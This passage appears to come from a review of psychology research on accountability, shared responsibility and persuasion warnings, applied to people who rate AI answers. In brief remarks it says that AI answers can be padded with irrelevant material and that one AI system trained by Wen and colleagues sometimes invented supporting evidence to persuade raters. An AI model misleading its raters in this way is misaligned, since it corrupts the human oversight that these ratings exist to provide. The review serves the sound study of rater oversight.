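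Participants who knew their partner's views moved towards them, by about 0.7 points for a liberal partner and 0.4 for a conservative one, but only if they had written down their thoughts first. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues. If agreeing with the audience were an effortless habit, people who marked their positions straight away should have shifted just as much. They concluded that the participants who wrote their thoughts first had tried to see the issue as their partner did and had partly come to agree. Adjusting for the listed thoughts reduced the shift but did not eliminate it.

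This makes conformity harder to detect in a rater. She may think about the question at some length, mostly from her reviewer's point of view, and write a sincere explanation of a choice she would not have made alone. Chaiken and Ledgerwood's participants who were thinking about getting along with a discussion partner did something similar.

A known audience has this effect on people at work too. Tetlock and colleagues cite research showing that negotiators find it harder to compromise when they must justify the outcome to the people they represent, probably because those people want them to look tough. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and it could lead them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to.

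### Defending a position already taken

Among participants who marked their positions first, accountability lowered complexity instead. Those who expected to justify their views scored between 1.32 and 1.47, whoever the audience was, while those who answered to nobody scored 1.64. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering. A person who has already stated a view and must soon defend it does not want to seem unwilling to stand by it, so she looks for reasons why she is right.

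Participants who answered to nobody wrote equally complex thoughts whether they stated their position before or after writing them. Thinking became simpler only among those who had to answer for a position they had already taken. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw that found the same tendency in decisions about money. Decision makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their own jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

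The experiment shows that explanations people write after taking a position are a poor guide to how they reached it. It does not show that taking a position first led to worse positions, because thoughts written afterwards could not have influenced them. If a company asks its raters to choose an answer and then explain the choice, accountability will probably make their explanations more one-sided. Asking for notes on both answers before the choice would be closer to the condition in which accountability made people more thoughtful. Raters who know they must justify a choice may also need time to think before making it, since the positions of accountable participants who answered straight away did not differ reliably from those of participants who did not have to justify their views.

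Accountable participants felt more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and less comfortable with the experiment, but they also liked it more and had more fun.

### Judgement errors that accountability reduced

In a second 1983 study, Tetlock tested whether accountability could prevent the primacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to early information and to interpret later information based on it. Participants read evidence for and against a murder defendant, in different orders, and then judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Without accountability, the order of the evidence influenced their judgements. Participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their judgement showed no primacy effect and remembered more of the evidence.

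Other participants learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement, and they showed the primacy effect, like those who did not have to justify theirs. If accountability only made people more cautious when they stated a verdict, telling them after they had read the evidence should have worked just as well as telling them before. It did not, so accountability probably changed how people read the evidence. By the time these participants were told, they had already interpreted the later facts to fit their first impression. Telling raters at the end of a batch that someone will review it is therefore unlikely to improve the judgements in it.

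Tetlock's 1985 study examined a different error. People who read an essay arguing for one side of an issue tend to assume that the writer believes it, even when they know the side was assigned. Psychologists call this overattribution, because readers attribute to the writer's character what the situation explains. Participants read an essay for or against affirmative action and learned whether its writer had chosen the side. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their impression of the writer made more allowance for the assignment. Those who learned this only afterwards made the usual error.

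In both studies, participants in the control condition relied on what came to mind first. Tetlock could not check the verdicts and impressions for accuracy, because they had no correct answers. In an experiment he published with Kim in 1987, participants predicted how particular people had answered a personality test, so he and Kim could measure accuracy. Those who expected to justify their predictions made more accurate ones, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Tetlock and colleagues note that other experimenters had made people more overconfident by raising the importance of a judgement. On this evidence, accountability and greater importance are not interchangeable ways to make people careful, since accountability reduced overconfidence and greater importance increased it.

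This is the closest of Tetlock's experiments to a rater's task, because a prediction about a test answer is right or wrong. But the participants judged facts about a person, not a text designed to convince them, and the information they had overlooked was useful once they paid attention to it. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* reviews methods for reducing bias and lists, as one condition for accountability to help, that people are making an error because they fail to use all the relevant information, which is a different problem from an answer padded with irrelevant information.

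### Irrelevant facts and the dilution effect

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, used a task in which paying attention to more information makes people's judgements worse. Earlier experiments had found that people draw strong conclusions from one useful fact and weaker ones when irrelevant facts accompany it, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The usual explanation is that people judge by resemblance. A student who studies three hours a week resembles a typical student with poor grades, and he seems less typical once we know that he plays tennis and is cheerful, although neither fact is evidence about his grades.

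The 160 students in the experiment estimated the grade point average of a student called Robert, who studied either 31 or 3 hours a week. They also estimated how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, abused children. David either had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, or wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school.

Some participants read only these useful facts. Others also read irrelevant ones, such as that Robert's friends thought him honest, or that David had injured his back skiing. In a pretest, at least 80% of students had judged each irrelevant fact to be of no value for the prediction. Two further groups read additional useful facts, which supported either the same prediction as the original ones or the opposite prediction. Before seeing any evidence, half of the participants in each group were told to expect a taped interview about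 how they had formed their impressions.

Tetlock and Boettger reported how far each group's predictions lay from the average, which was 3.0 for grades and 6 on an 11-point scale for child abuse. Doubling this distance gives the gap between the predictions for a hard-working and an idle Robert, or for a suspicious and an innocent-seeming David. Like the gap between responses to strong and weak arguments in the persuasion experiments, it shows how much the useful evidence influenced the judgement.

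| What participants read | Robert, no interview | Robert, interview expected | David, no interview | David, interview expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only | 1.15 | 1.24 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Useful and irrelevant facts | 0.63 | 0.22 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Useful facts and contrary ones | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Useful facts and supporting ones | 1.34 | 1.56 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

Irrelevant facts cut the gap in Robert's predicted grades by almost half when participants did not expect an interview. When they expected one, the gap shrank by more than four fifths, to about the same size as for accountable participants who read conflicting evidence. The predictions about David followed the same pattern. The extra dilution among accountable participants was statistically significant for both Robert and David.

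The accountable participants' predictions were no milder than those of the other participants when they had only the useful facts, and were more extreme when they had supporting facts as well. Caution alone does not explain this, because a general tendency to avoid extreme predictions should have made their predictions milder whatever they read.

Tetlock and Boettger think that accountable participants worked harder to find a use for every fact. When they read irrelevant facts, the average complexity of their thoughts about Robert was 2.10, compared with 1.50 for participants who did not expect an interview. Some of the reasoning in their notes was strained. One participant decided that Robert was emotionally unstable, and so would get poor grades, because he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Another decided that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial. A third inferred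 from his occasional tennis that he had energy to spare and would do well. Adjusting for complexity weakened the link between accountability and milder predictions but did not remove it, so harder thinking probably explains only part of the effect.

Tetlock and Boettger also give a reason not to call the effect an error. In ordinary conversation, people seldom mention irrelevant things, so a participant who receives four facts about Robert from a researcher can reasonably assume that they matter. If she expects an interview, she may also assume that the researcher wants to hear about all of them. The experimenters had told participants that they might not find the information useful and could answer with the average, but this may not have been enough to overcome the assumption. Tetlock and Boettger expect the effect to disappear when nobody could connect the extra facts with the question.

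### A long, padded explanation

Models learn to be verbose from human preferences, so an AI answer may contain a lot of material that has no bearing on whether it is correct. A rater who assumes that every detail is there for a reason, as she might when listening to a sensible person, will look for a use for each one, and will probably look harder if she has to justify her rating.

Suppose an AI system explains how to work out the tax on a house sale and applies an exemption that no longer exists. The rest of the answer contains correct definitions, a tidy timetable and sound general advice. A rater who knows that the exemption has ended can reject the answer despite this padding. But if she only has a doubt about the exemption, that doubt is one useful piece of evidence among many neutral ones, like Robert's three hours of study. She may reason that the answer is mostly accurate, that the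 definitions show care, and that the exemption is probably right too. If she has to justify her rating, she can mention plenty of the padding.

Supporting facts may mislead raters more than irrelevant ones. Accountable participants responded more strongly than others to additional facts that pointed the same way. This was sensible because the facts were true, but an AI system may invent its evidence, as the one Wen and colleagues trained sometimes did. A rater who gives more weight to each additional reason will be more convinced by a wrong answer with five invented reasons than by one with two. The size of this risk is unknown, because the participants in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment were not raters, and they predicted a student's grades rather than checking an explanation.

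Tetlock and Mellers (2011) list more cases of accountability helping and harming judgment in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts. Accountability has made people attend more to evidence against their hypotheses and judge more accurately which things in their surroundings go together. It has also made them more susceptible to weak cues and to reasoning that is superficially plausible but wrong. The last finding, from a 2003 study by Barber and colleagues, is the most worrying for a company whose raters must judge persuasive answers.

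Tetlock and Mellers also argue that accountability can improve people's discrimination only if it changes how they process information or what information they look for. Otherwise, it can only move their threshold. Tetlock's experiments suggest that accountability can change how people process information, but in the dilution experiment the change made them worse at telling a hard-working student from an idle one.

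### The conditions for better thinking

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that it is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. This also depends on people believing that the audience cares about accuracy, is more interested in how they reached their judgement than in any particular conclusion, is reasonably well informed, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

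Tetlock's experiments most directly support the condition about timing. In the 1983 and 1985 studies, telling people before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their views reduced the error, but telling them afterwards did not. The 1983 and 1989 studies of policy issues also support the condition that the audience's views should be unknown. Lerner and Tetlock compiled the full list by comparing many studies, so it is less certain how much each of the other conditions matters on its own.

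There is some evidence that the audience should be well informed. Tetlock and colleagues compare accountability with expecting to pass on one's impressions to someone who knows nothing of the subject. Accountability reduced overattribution, but expecting to inform such a listener increased it. People who will be a listener's only source have reason to prepare a simple, clear story, whereas a listener who may know as much as they do could notice what they left out. A reviewer who has not read the AI answer, or could not follow it, would therefore be a poor audience for a rater.

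Whether a request for justification seems legitimate depends partly on its wording. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that a few words can turn a polite request into a demand, as when "we ask that you explain" becomes "you will be required to explain". Asking people to defend their views sounds like an accusation, while asking them to help someone understand those views sounds like curiosity. Patil and colleagues suspect that many laboratory studies sent friendlier signals in some conditions than in others, and that this explains part of the benefit attributed to accountability.

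They also doubt whether the results carry over to organisations, because participants in most of these experiments did not know how their evaluators thought people should reach a judgement. Employees usually do know, and they may follow the approved method even when it is a bad one. A company that gives its raters detailed written guidelines has told them how it wants them to judge, but it might still conceal which of the two answers the reviewer prefers. On a factual question, a reviewer can make it clear that he cares about accuracy without revealing what he thinks the answer is.

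Tetlock's participants answered to a stranger once and had no record to defend. A rater who works for the same reviewer for months will learn his preferences from his comments, so her audience is no longer unknown. In an interview in Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people must respect their audience and must not feel pressure to justify what they have said or done before. A rater who has accepted similar answers all week has, in effect, already taken a position on the next one, and changing her mind would mean admitting that the earlier ratings were wrong.

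Tetlock said in that interview that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." According to *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, a meta-analysis found that accountability's effect on how people rate others' performance varied greatly, depending among other things on whether the raters answered to a superior or to the people they were rating. In an experiment in the same article, accountability did not improve people's moral judgements, whether they had to answer for how they reached a judgement or for the judgement itself.

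## Answering for the method, for the result, or as one of many judges

A company that wants to hold its raters accountable must choose between asking how they reached a judgement (process accountability) and checking only whether the judgement proved right (outcome accountability). It must also decide who will review the raters and whether several of them will judge the same AI answer, since each may then feel less responsible for the judgement.

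### The laboratory case for process accountability

Experimenters usually make people accountable for process by telling them in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning, in writing or in an interview. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, distinguishes two versions of outcome accountability. In one, people have to explain the result they achieved. In the other, the experimenter evaluates the result without asking for an explanation. This second version is closer to a bonus scheme than to accountability in Tetlock's sense.

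Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared process and outcome accountability in 1996, in experiments where participants judged other people's attitudes. Patil and colleagues report that process accountability produced better-calibrated probability judgements. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements she gives a 70% chance turn out to be true. Discrimination is the separate ability to tell true statements from false ones. If half of all the statements are true, someone who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination.

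Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that answering for results puts people under stress without telling them how to do better, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player. People who answer for their method can feel safe as long as they use a procedure they can defend. However, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, note that the process-accountable participants also considered irrelevant information more often, as Tetlock and Boettger's participants did when they expected an interview about Robert's grades.

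Other laboratory experiments also favoured process accountability, but Patil and colleagues suspect that such studies send friendlier signals to the process group, which may explain part of the advantage. In the 1996 experiments and several others, the process group expected an interview about how they had made their decisions, while the outcome group only received money for good results.

Process accountability can also make some choices worse. Patil and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which it made people more susceptible to decoys, which are inferior options that make a similar option look better by comparison. A rater ranking three AI answers could make this mistake, choosing B over a better A because "B is clearly better than C" is an easy reason to give.

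*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, which appeared in 2011 in the journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, also challenges the general preference for process accountability. In its three experiments, participants judged cases from several features. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each feature adds a fixed amount to the total, but not in complex tasks, where the importance of one feature depends on the others. Checking an AI answer against a list of required points resembles the simple tasks. Judging a legal argument is more like the complex ones, because one missing exception can invalidate an otherwise correct argument.

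Hoffmann and colleagues then found no benefit from process accountability in either kind of task. In their first experiment, 144 people in Berlin learned to estimate how poisonous invented bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots, whose effects depended on one another. In 20 of 250 training trials, chosen at random, one group had to explain their estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. The better an explanation worked, the greater the chance of winning a €50 voucher. A second group only said how much each feature had contributed, and a third did neither. All three groups learned equally well and mostly used the same strategies. Process accountability also made no difference in the second experiment, which used a simple additive task where it should have helped.

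One possible reason is that everyone in the first experiment saw the correct value after each estimate and earned points for accuracy. Having to explain an estimate may add little to such good feedback. Raters seldom learn whether they were right, so explaining their ratings could still help them.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little time to learn from their mistakes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, including Tetlock, 2017) compared process and outcome accountability over ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015, in a forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants, nearly all university graduates, could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June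 2015. They gave probabilities, wrote justifications and could change their forecasts until a question closed.

All the participants took a 90-minute course on forecasting. It taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before, and to review their past mistakes. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three regimes:

- Under outcome accountability, only the accuracy of their forecasts counted.
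- Under process accountability, only the quality of their method counted, and the researchers assured them that bad luck on a question would not lower their scores.
- Under a hybrid regime, accuracy and method counted equally.

Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. Participants knew the general approach but not which habits counted toward the score. The second half came from other trained forecasters, who rated the written justifications for usefulness and for how well they applied the course. On average, about 11 people rated each justification.

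Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. It runs from 0 (best) to 2. A forecaster who gives 75% to the correct answer of a yes-or-no question scores 0.125, and one who gives 50% scores 0.5. The table shows the scores of each group's averaged forecasts, and its last column shows how often readers changed their own forecasts after reading a justification from that group.

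| Regime | Brier score of the averaged forecasts | Justifications that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The process group was significantly less accurate than the other two, but the difference was modest. A forecaster who always gave the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of about 63% would score 0.28, and one who gave it about 59% would score 0.33. The difference was even smaller among individual forecasters, and it was reliable on only one of the two measures of accuracy.

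Individual forecasters under the process and outcome regimes were about equally accurate on questions that appeared early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Chang and colleagues had thought that guidelines might give the process group an early advantage, but they did not. They think the outcome group did better later because people who answer for results are free to try out strategies and keep those that work, while people who answer for their method stay close to the approved one. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which people accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow a rule that the experimenters had given them, though this kind of independence helps only if people can find something better than the rule.

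The guidelines themselves do not seem to have been the problem. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using them more often were more accurate, though this may only mean that diligent people both used the guidelines more and forecast better.

Whether forecasters were accountable at all appeared to matter more than the kind of accountability. On a separate platform, forecasters who answered to nobody scored 0.41, against 0.28 for a group accountable for outcomes. But Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign people to the first group, which also received no training or feedback. Feedback could explain much of the difference, though training probably explains little, because untrained forecasters accountable for outcomes scored 0.27, about the same as trained ones.

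Differences in feedback also complicate the comparison between process and outcome accountability. The outcome group received an accuracy score whenever one of its questions closed, about three times a month. The process group received process scores monthly and could see how questions had turned out, but it got detailed accuracy scores only after the season. Chang and colleagues concede that simpler and faster feedback may have given outcome accountability an unfair advantage. The tournament undermines the general preference for process accountability, but it does not show that answering for results would be better if both groups learned their accuracy equally quickly.

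Process accountability helped forecasters share what they knew. Readers, who saw each justification without its author's name or probability, changed their minds more often after reading justifications from the process and hybrid groups. About 85% of all changes improved the reader's accuracy, and the average improvement per change was about the same whichever group had written the justification. So the process group's justifications were no more informative, and they helped readers more only because they were more persuasive.

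This would be a disadvantage where more of the justifications were wrong. If a company scores raters on how well they explain their choices, they may learn to write explanations that satisfy a reviewer even when their ratings are wrong.

Outcome accountability worked in the tournament because every question eventually had a definite answer. A company can judge raters this way only on AI answers whose correctness it already knows. For other answers, it may compare ratings with a supervisor's opinion, so "being right" means agreeing with the supervisor.

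### Expecting a supervisor's review

*The social context of accountability*, a study from Virginia Tech, tested what happens when people who rate others' performance expect a supervisor to review their ratings. The study had 191 women rate an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback based on their justifications for the ratings, which resembles process accountability. Some expected a reward that depended on how close their ratings came to the interviewer's true scores, which resembles outcome accountability. Others expected both or neither. Half of the women also learned that the supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively.

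The women who were accountable and knew the supervisor's opinion rated more harshly than the other groups, and their average rating was further from the average of the true scores. This shift is similar to a change in the acceptance threshold.

If Tetlock's results with unknown audiences apply to ratings, accountability should have helped the women who did not know the supervisor's opinion. The study predicted that they would think in more complex ways and rate separate aspects of the performance more accurately, but they did neither. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because the 191 participants were divided among eight combinations of conditions, with only about 24 in each.

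Knowing the supervisor's opinion did not make the women think less carefully when they expected both feedback on their justifications and a reward for accuracy. Nobody had predicted this result, and it comes from a single small experiment, so it may be due to chance. The forecasting tournament gives it some support, since the hybrid group was almost as accurate as the outcome group and nearly as good as the process group at sharing knowledge.

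Ratings can also become too generous. Sluga writes that managers in companies who must answer to the employees they rate often rate them too highly, because the employees want high ratings. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) lists a well-known experiment on this kind of pressure, by Klimoski and Inks (1990), among the cases in which accountability led to flawed evaluations. Sluga suggests making managers also answer to a second audience that prefers lower ratings, such as a committee that compares ratings across managers. Hall and colleagues found 57 empirical articles on accountability in organisations published since 1998, and describe the results overall as mixed.

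The experiment with advertising staff in *Do the Right Thing* shows that a reviewer can also change what evidence people rely on. Participants from account service, research and creative departments first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements. They then received research data on the advertisements and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Some expected to be accountable for their predictions, and the research was more useful for some participants than for others.

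Account and research staff who were held accountable relied more on the research than those who were not, while accountable creative staff relied on it less. Each group moved towards what its supervisors were likely to favour, which was numbers and analysis for account and research staff, and empathy and personal judgement for creative staff. Accountability can therefore make it harder for people from different departments to agree. One clear advantage was that accountable staff examined the research closely and relied more on their own judgement when the research gave them little information about consumers.

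Suppose a company has lawyers review one team of raters and editors review another. The first team may come to look mainly for missing exceptions, and the second for clear writing. If the company combines the two teams' ratings, it may mistake the effect of having different reviewers for a real disagreement about which answers are good. This extrapolates from a single simulated meeting about advertisements, but the professionals in it were doing work similar to their usual work.

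Accountability also made the advertising staff more confident in their predictions, whether or not these were accurate. Tetlock and Kim found the opposite when participants had to justify predictions about personality tests, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that people felt less confident in trials where they had to explain themselves. A company should therefore not treat a rater's growing confidence as a sign that review is improving her judgement.

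### Judging alone or as one of many

Companies often ask several people to rate the same AI answer, and a rater who knows this may assume that the others will catch whatever she misses. In 1980, Petty, Harkins and Williams tested how shared responsibility affects people who evaluate arguments. Participants evaluated a text with either strong or weak arguments, and believed either that they were its only evaluator or that they were one of many. Those who thought they were the only evaluator judged strong arguments more favourably and weak ones less favourably than those who thought they shared the task.

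Sole responsibility thus had the same effect as a personal stake did in the exam experiment. This study is closer to a rater's work in one respect, because its participants knew they were evaluating the text, while the students in the exam experiment thought they were rating a recording. A company can also create this condition without a cover story, by telling a rater when she is the only person who will judge an answer.

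The finding comes from one laboratory study. As in the exam experiment, the researchers defined strong arguments by how convincing people found them, so the study does not show that a sole evaluator would detect a convincing error.

*Cognitive effort in additive task groups* supports the idea that people put less thought into a judgement they share. In the first of its two experiments, 23 men evaluated a series of job descriptions, and some of them believed they shared responsibility for the task. Mathematical models of how each man judged the jobs served as a measure of his effort. This tests effort more directly than asking people how hard they worked, because a model fitted to someone's ratings can show which features of a job influenced that person and how consistently. The men who shared responsibility put in less effort, but the sample was very small.

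The telephone answering machine experiment by Chaiken and Maheswaran supports the same conclusion, but the participants who believed that individual opinions hardly counted also believed that the machine would not be sold where they lived. Either belief could explain why they ignored the arguments.

Psychologists call the loss of effort in groups social loafing, and they have found it in tasks as different as pumping air, solving mazes and evaluating poems. One explanation is that nobody can tell who contributed what. Paid raters are usually less anonymous, since a company can record each rating under the rater's name and compare it with the others. This may restore some of the lost effort, but it can also give raters a reason to guess what the others will choose, since a rater who differs from the rest is the most likely to have to explain the choice.

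## Warning people that a message is meant to persuade

A company could warn its raters with a single line above each AI answer, which would cost far less than reviewing their ratings. A warning does not give raters a stake in the answer or make them accountable to anyone, so it can help only by changing how they read it. People do seem to become wary when they expect persuasion, as when a stranger on the phone is a little too friendly and they suspect a sales pitch. Psychologists have mostly assumed this too, and one reason they hide the purpose of their persuasion experiments is to keep participants from resisting the message.

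Some experimenters tell participants only that a message is meant to change their minds, which is a warning of persuasive intent. Others announce the message's topic and position, and some do both. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of such experiments in two meta-analyses, one of attitudes measured before the message arrived and one of attitudes measured after it. Both included only messages that contradicted what participants already thought. Each effect is expressed as d, the difference between warned and unwarned people's attitudes in standard deviations, which is negative when the warning moved people away from the message's position. This d is different from the d′ of signal-detection theory, and it does not measure whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

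### Petty and Cacioppo's experiments of 1977 and 1979

In two experiments published in 1977, Petty and Cacioppo told students the topic and position of a coming message and asked them to write down their thoughts before they received it. The warned students wrote down objections to the message and reasons for their own views. After the message, they were less favourable to its position than students who had received neither a warning nor a message, by 0.74 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. The second experiment was small, with 30 warned students and 15 others in this comparison.

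Writing down their thoughts may have added to the students' resistance by making them think about a topic they might otherwise have ignored. Wood and Quinn found three studies with this exercise, including the two from 1977. The average effect was −0.64 in those studies and −0.38 in studies without the exercise, but this difference could be due to chance.

In the first experiment, Petty and Cacioppo also varied how long students waited between the warning and the message. Wood and Quinn analysed this experiment with two others that varied the wait. Warned people who waited 2 to 10 minutes resisted more than those who received the message at once (d = −0.34). All three experiments used topics that mattered to participants, such as limits on teenage driving, higher bus and subway fares or a comprehensive exam. Across the wider set of studies, a delay made no reliable difference, and Wood and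 Quinn conclude that time to think helps only people who already want to use it.

In another experiment, published in 1979, Petty and Cacioppo warned some students only that the message was intended to persuade them, and the message followed immediately. They varied personal relevance by telling some students that a new university policy would take effect soon and others that it would take effect in the distant future. When the policy was due soon, the warning lowered agreement by 1.32 standard deviations (20 warned students and 21 unwarned). If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average warned student in this group was less favourable than about nine in ten unwarned students. When the policy was far off, the warning lowered agreement by only 0.17 standard deviations, which is not reliably different from zero.

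In the 1977 study, students knew what the message would argue, so they could prepare objections. In the 1979 study, students did not know the topic when they received the warning and had no time to prepare, yet those with a stake still resisted strongly. Preparing objections can therefore explain only part of the resistance.

### Four explanations and what follows from each

Researchers have offered several explanations of what a warning does. The simplest is that people who know what is coming search their memories for objections before it arrives, as the students did in 1977. Another is that the warning makes people look for the message's faults and pass over its merits as they read, which is biased elaboration in Petty and Cacioppo's sense. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, they note that a warning of persuasive intent can affect whether people's thoughts favour or oppose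 the message, as well as how much they think about it.

A third explanation comes from Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance. People who sense that someone is limiting their freedom to choose feel an urge to reassert it, which they can do by rejecting what the other person wants. Knowles and Linn (2004), in *Resistance and Persuasion*, explain that blatant and demanding requests provoke more reactance than subtle ones, and that people may come to like a forbidden option even more. Reactance does not require careful thought about the topic. In a 1986 experiment by Fukada, participants warned of persuasive intent were more worried than others, at least before the message, that someone would manipulate their opinions.

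McGuire and Millman proposed in 1965 that a warning can also make people feel gullible. Someone who expects a message to persuade her can protect her pride by moving towards its position beforehand, so that it seems to have changed her mind very little. The warning would therefore make people agree more, at least for a time.

| Explanation | Before the message | After the message | What should strengthen the effect |
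|---|---|---|---|
| Counterarguing in advance | Resistance, if people know the topic and position | Resistance | Time to think, and a topic that matters |
| Biased reading | No effect | Resistance, whatever the warning says | A topic that matters |
| Reactance | Resistance | Resistance | A warning that names the intent to persuade |
| Avoiding feeling gullible | Agreement | No lasting effect | An expert source, or a message known to be persuasive |

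### Agreement before the message arrives

On average, people who were warned shifted their attitudes towards the message's position before they received it (d = 0.37, 20 studies). They shifted most when they had reason to expect that the message would persuade them. The average shift was 0.71 when they were told the message would come from an expert (12 studies), and there was almost no shift when they were told it would come from a peer (−0.04, three studies). The shift was 0.88 when experimenters reported that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive, compared with 0.34 when they only claimed that it was persuasive.

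Warnings that named the intent to persuade as well as the topic and position produced more agreement (0.42) than warnings that gave only the topic and position (0.22). This fits McGuire and Millman's explanation but is hard to reconcile with reactance, which predicts less agreement when a warning threatens people's freedom.

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues explained the shift differently. They suggested that people move to the middle of the scale because a moderate view looks reasonable to anyone they might have to discuss it with. If so, people should move even when they do not know which side the message will take, and move more when they expect to state their views in public. But in the three studies that announced only a topic, the average shift was a negligible 0.11. Participants who expected to answer privately on a questionnaire shifted by 0.40, while those who expected to discuss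 or defend their views did not shift reliably (−0.14, from only two studies). Wood and Quinn therefore think most of the shift was agreement with the source, but they allow that people may moderate their views when they expect an immediate discussion of a subject they care little about.

The agreement was also superficial. In seven studies, the experimenters told some participants that the message had been cancelled, and these participants' attitudes no longer differed reliably from those of people who had received no warning (d = 0.08). In two studies, an unrelated task after the warning kept some participants from thinking about the topic, and they agreed at least as much as usual (0.60). People who knew that a message existed but did not expect to receive it did not change their views either.

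Studies with expert sources also tended to describe the message as highly persuasive and to use factual topics, so Wood and Quinn could not separate the effects of these features. The average shift was 0.78 on factual topics and 0.30 on matters of taste or opinion. McGuire had expected the opposite, since people can excuse a change of mind about facts as open-mindedness. The expert sources in the factual studies may account for the difference.

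Raters usually read the answer straight after any warning, so an attitude shift that depends on waiting for the message may not affect their ratings. In one study, McGuire and Millman measured attitudes both before and after participants read the message. Warned participants shifted slightly towards the message beforehand (0.24, not reliably different from zero), and after reading it they were exactly as persuaded as participants who had received no warning. But the wording of a warning could still matter. Quinn and Wood (2004) say in *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals* that a warning that stresses people's gullibility may make them more susceptible. A notice that an AI system is extremely good at fooling people might therefore make some raters more willing to give in to it.

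### Resistance after the message

Once people had received the message, those who had been warned agreed with it less than those who had not (d = −0.38, 17 studies). If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average warned person was less favourable than about 65% of unwarned people. Fourteen of the 17 studies found some resistance, though in two of them it was close to zero. An earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies by Benoit (1998) found an average correlation of .18 between warning and resistance, equivalent to a d of about 0.37. Benoit thought the effect was much the same under all the conditions he compared, whereas Wood and Quinn found large differences between conditions.

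Personal relevance made the most difference to a warning's effect. Six experiments varied it, usually by changing the date of a university policy. The warning lowered agreement by 0.92 when the topic mattered to participants and by 0.01 when it did not. Seven other studies used only topics of little personal relevance, and their average effect was −0.23, so a warning may lower agreement slightly among people who don't care about the subject. But most of the effect seems to depend on people already having a personal stake in the subject, which raters generally lack.

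The content of the warning made little difference. The average effect was −0.45 when the warning gave only the intent to persuade (five studies), −0.42 when it gave only the topic and position (seven studies) and −0.39 when it gave the intent, topic and position (three studies). Reactance should have made warnings of intent clearly more effective than those that gave only the topic and position. Wood and Quinn do not rule out reactance, because few researchers checked whether participants felt their freedom was under threat.

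In four of the five studies that warned people only of the intent to persuade, the message followed immediately, so participants could not have prepared objections beforehand. The warning probably changed how they took in the arguments. When people knew the topic and position and had a few minutes before the message, they probably also prepared objections. The two processes can occur together, and both are biased because people look for reasons to keep their existing opinion.

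Warnings usually weakened a message's influence, although they reversed it in Petty and Cacioppo's 1977 experiments. Seven studies compared participants who received both a warning and a message with participants who received neither. The first group was still slightly closer to the message's position (d = 0.21), but the studies varied so much that the true average could be zero.

### More scepticism or better judgement

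For a company that collects ratings, it matters whether a warning makes people better at resisting weak arguments in particular (better discrimination) or only makes them resist all arguments more (a higher acceptance threshold). In the second case, the warning should reduce agreement about equally for weak and strong arguments.

Wood and Quinn coded the strength of the arguments in the studies that measured attitudes after the message. Neither the strength nor the number of arguments made a significant difference to the effect of the warning. This fits the idea that warnings make people harder to persuade with any argument better than the idea that warnings help people tell strong arguments from weak ones.

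The evidence is thin, though. Wood and Quinn mention the result only in a footnote that lists features without significant effects. They don't give the size of the difference or the number of studies with strong and weak arguments, which was at most 17. They also compared separate experiments, which differed in topic, source and much else.

To estimate roughly how large an effect this comparison could have missed, suppose the 17 studies had divided evenly between strong and weak arguments. Their results varied so much that the effect of a warning could have differed by up to about 0.4 standard deviations between the two halves by chance alone. In Johnson and Eagly's meta-analysis, a personal stake in an outcome widened the gap between strong and weak arguments by 1.14 in studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their associates, and by 0.13 in everyone else's. If warnings widened the gap by 1.14, Wood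 and Quinn would probably have noticed, but they could easily have missed an increase of 0.13.

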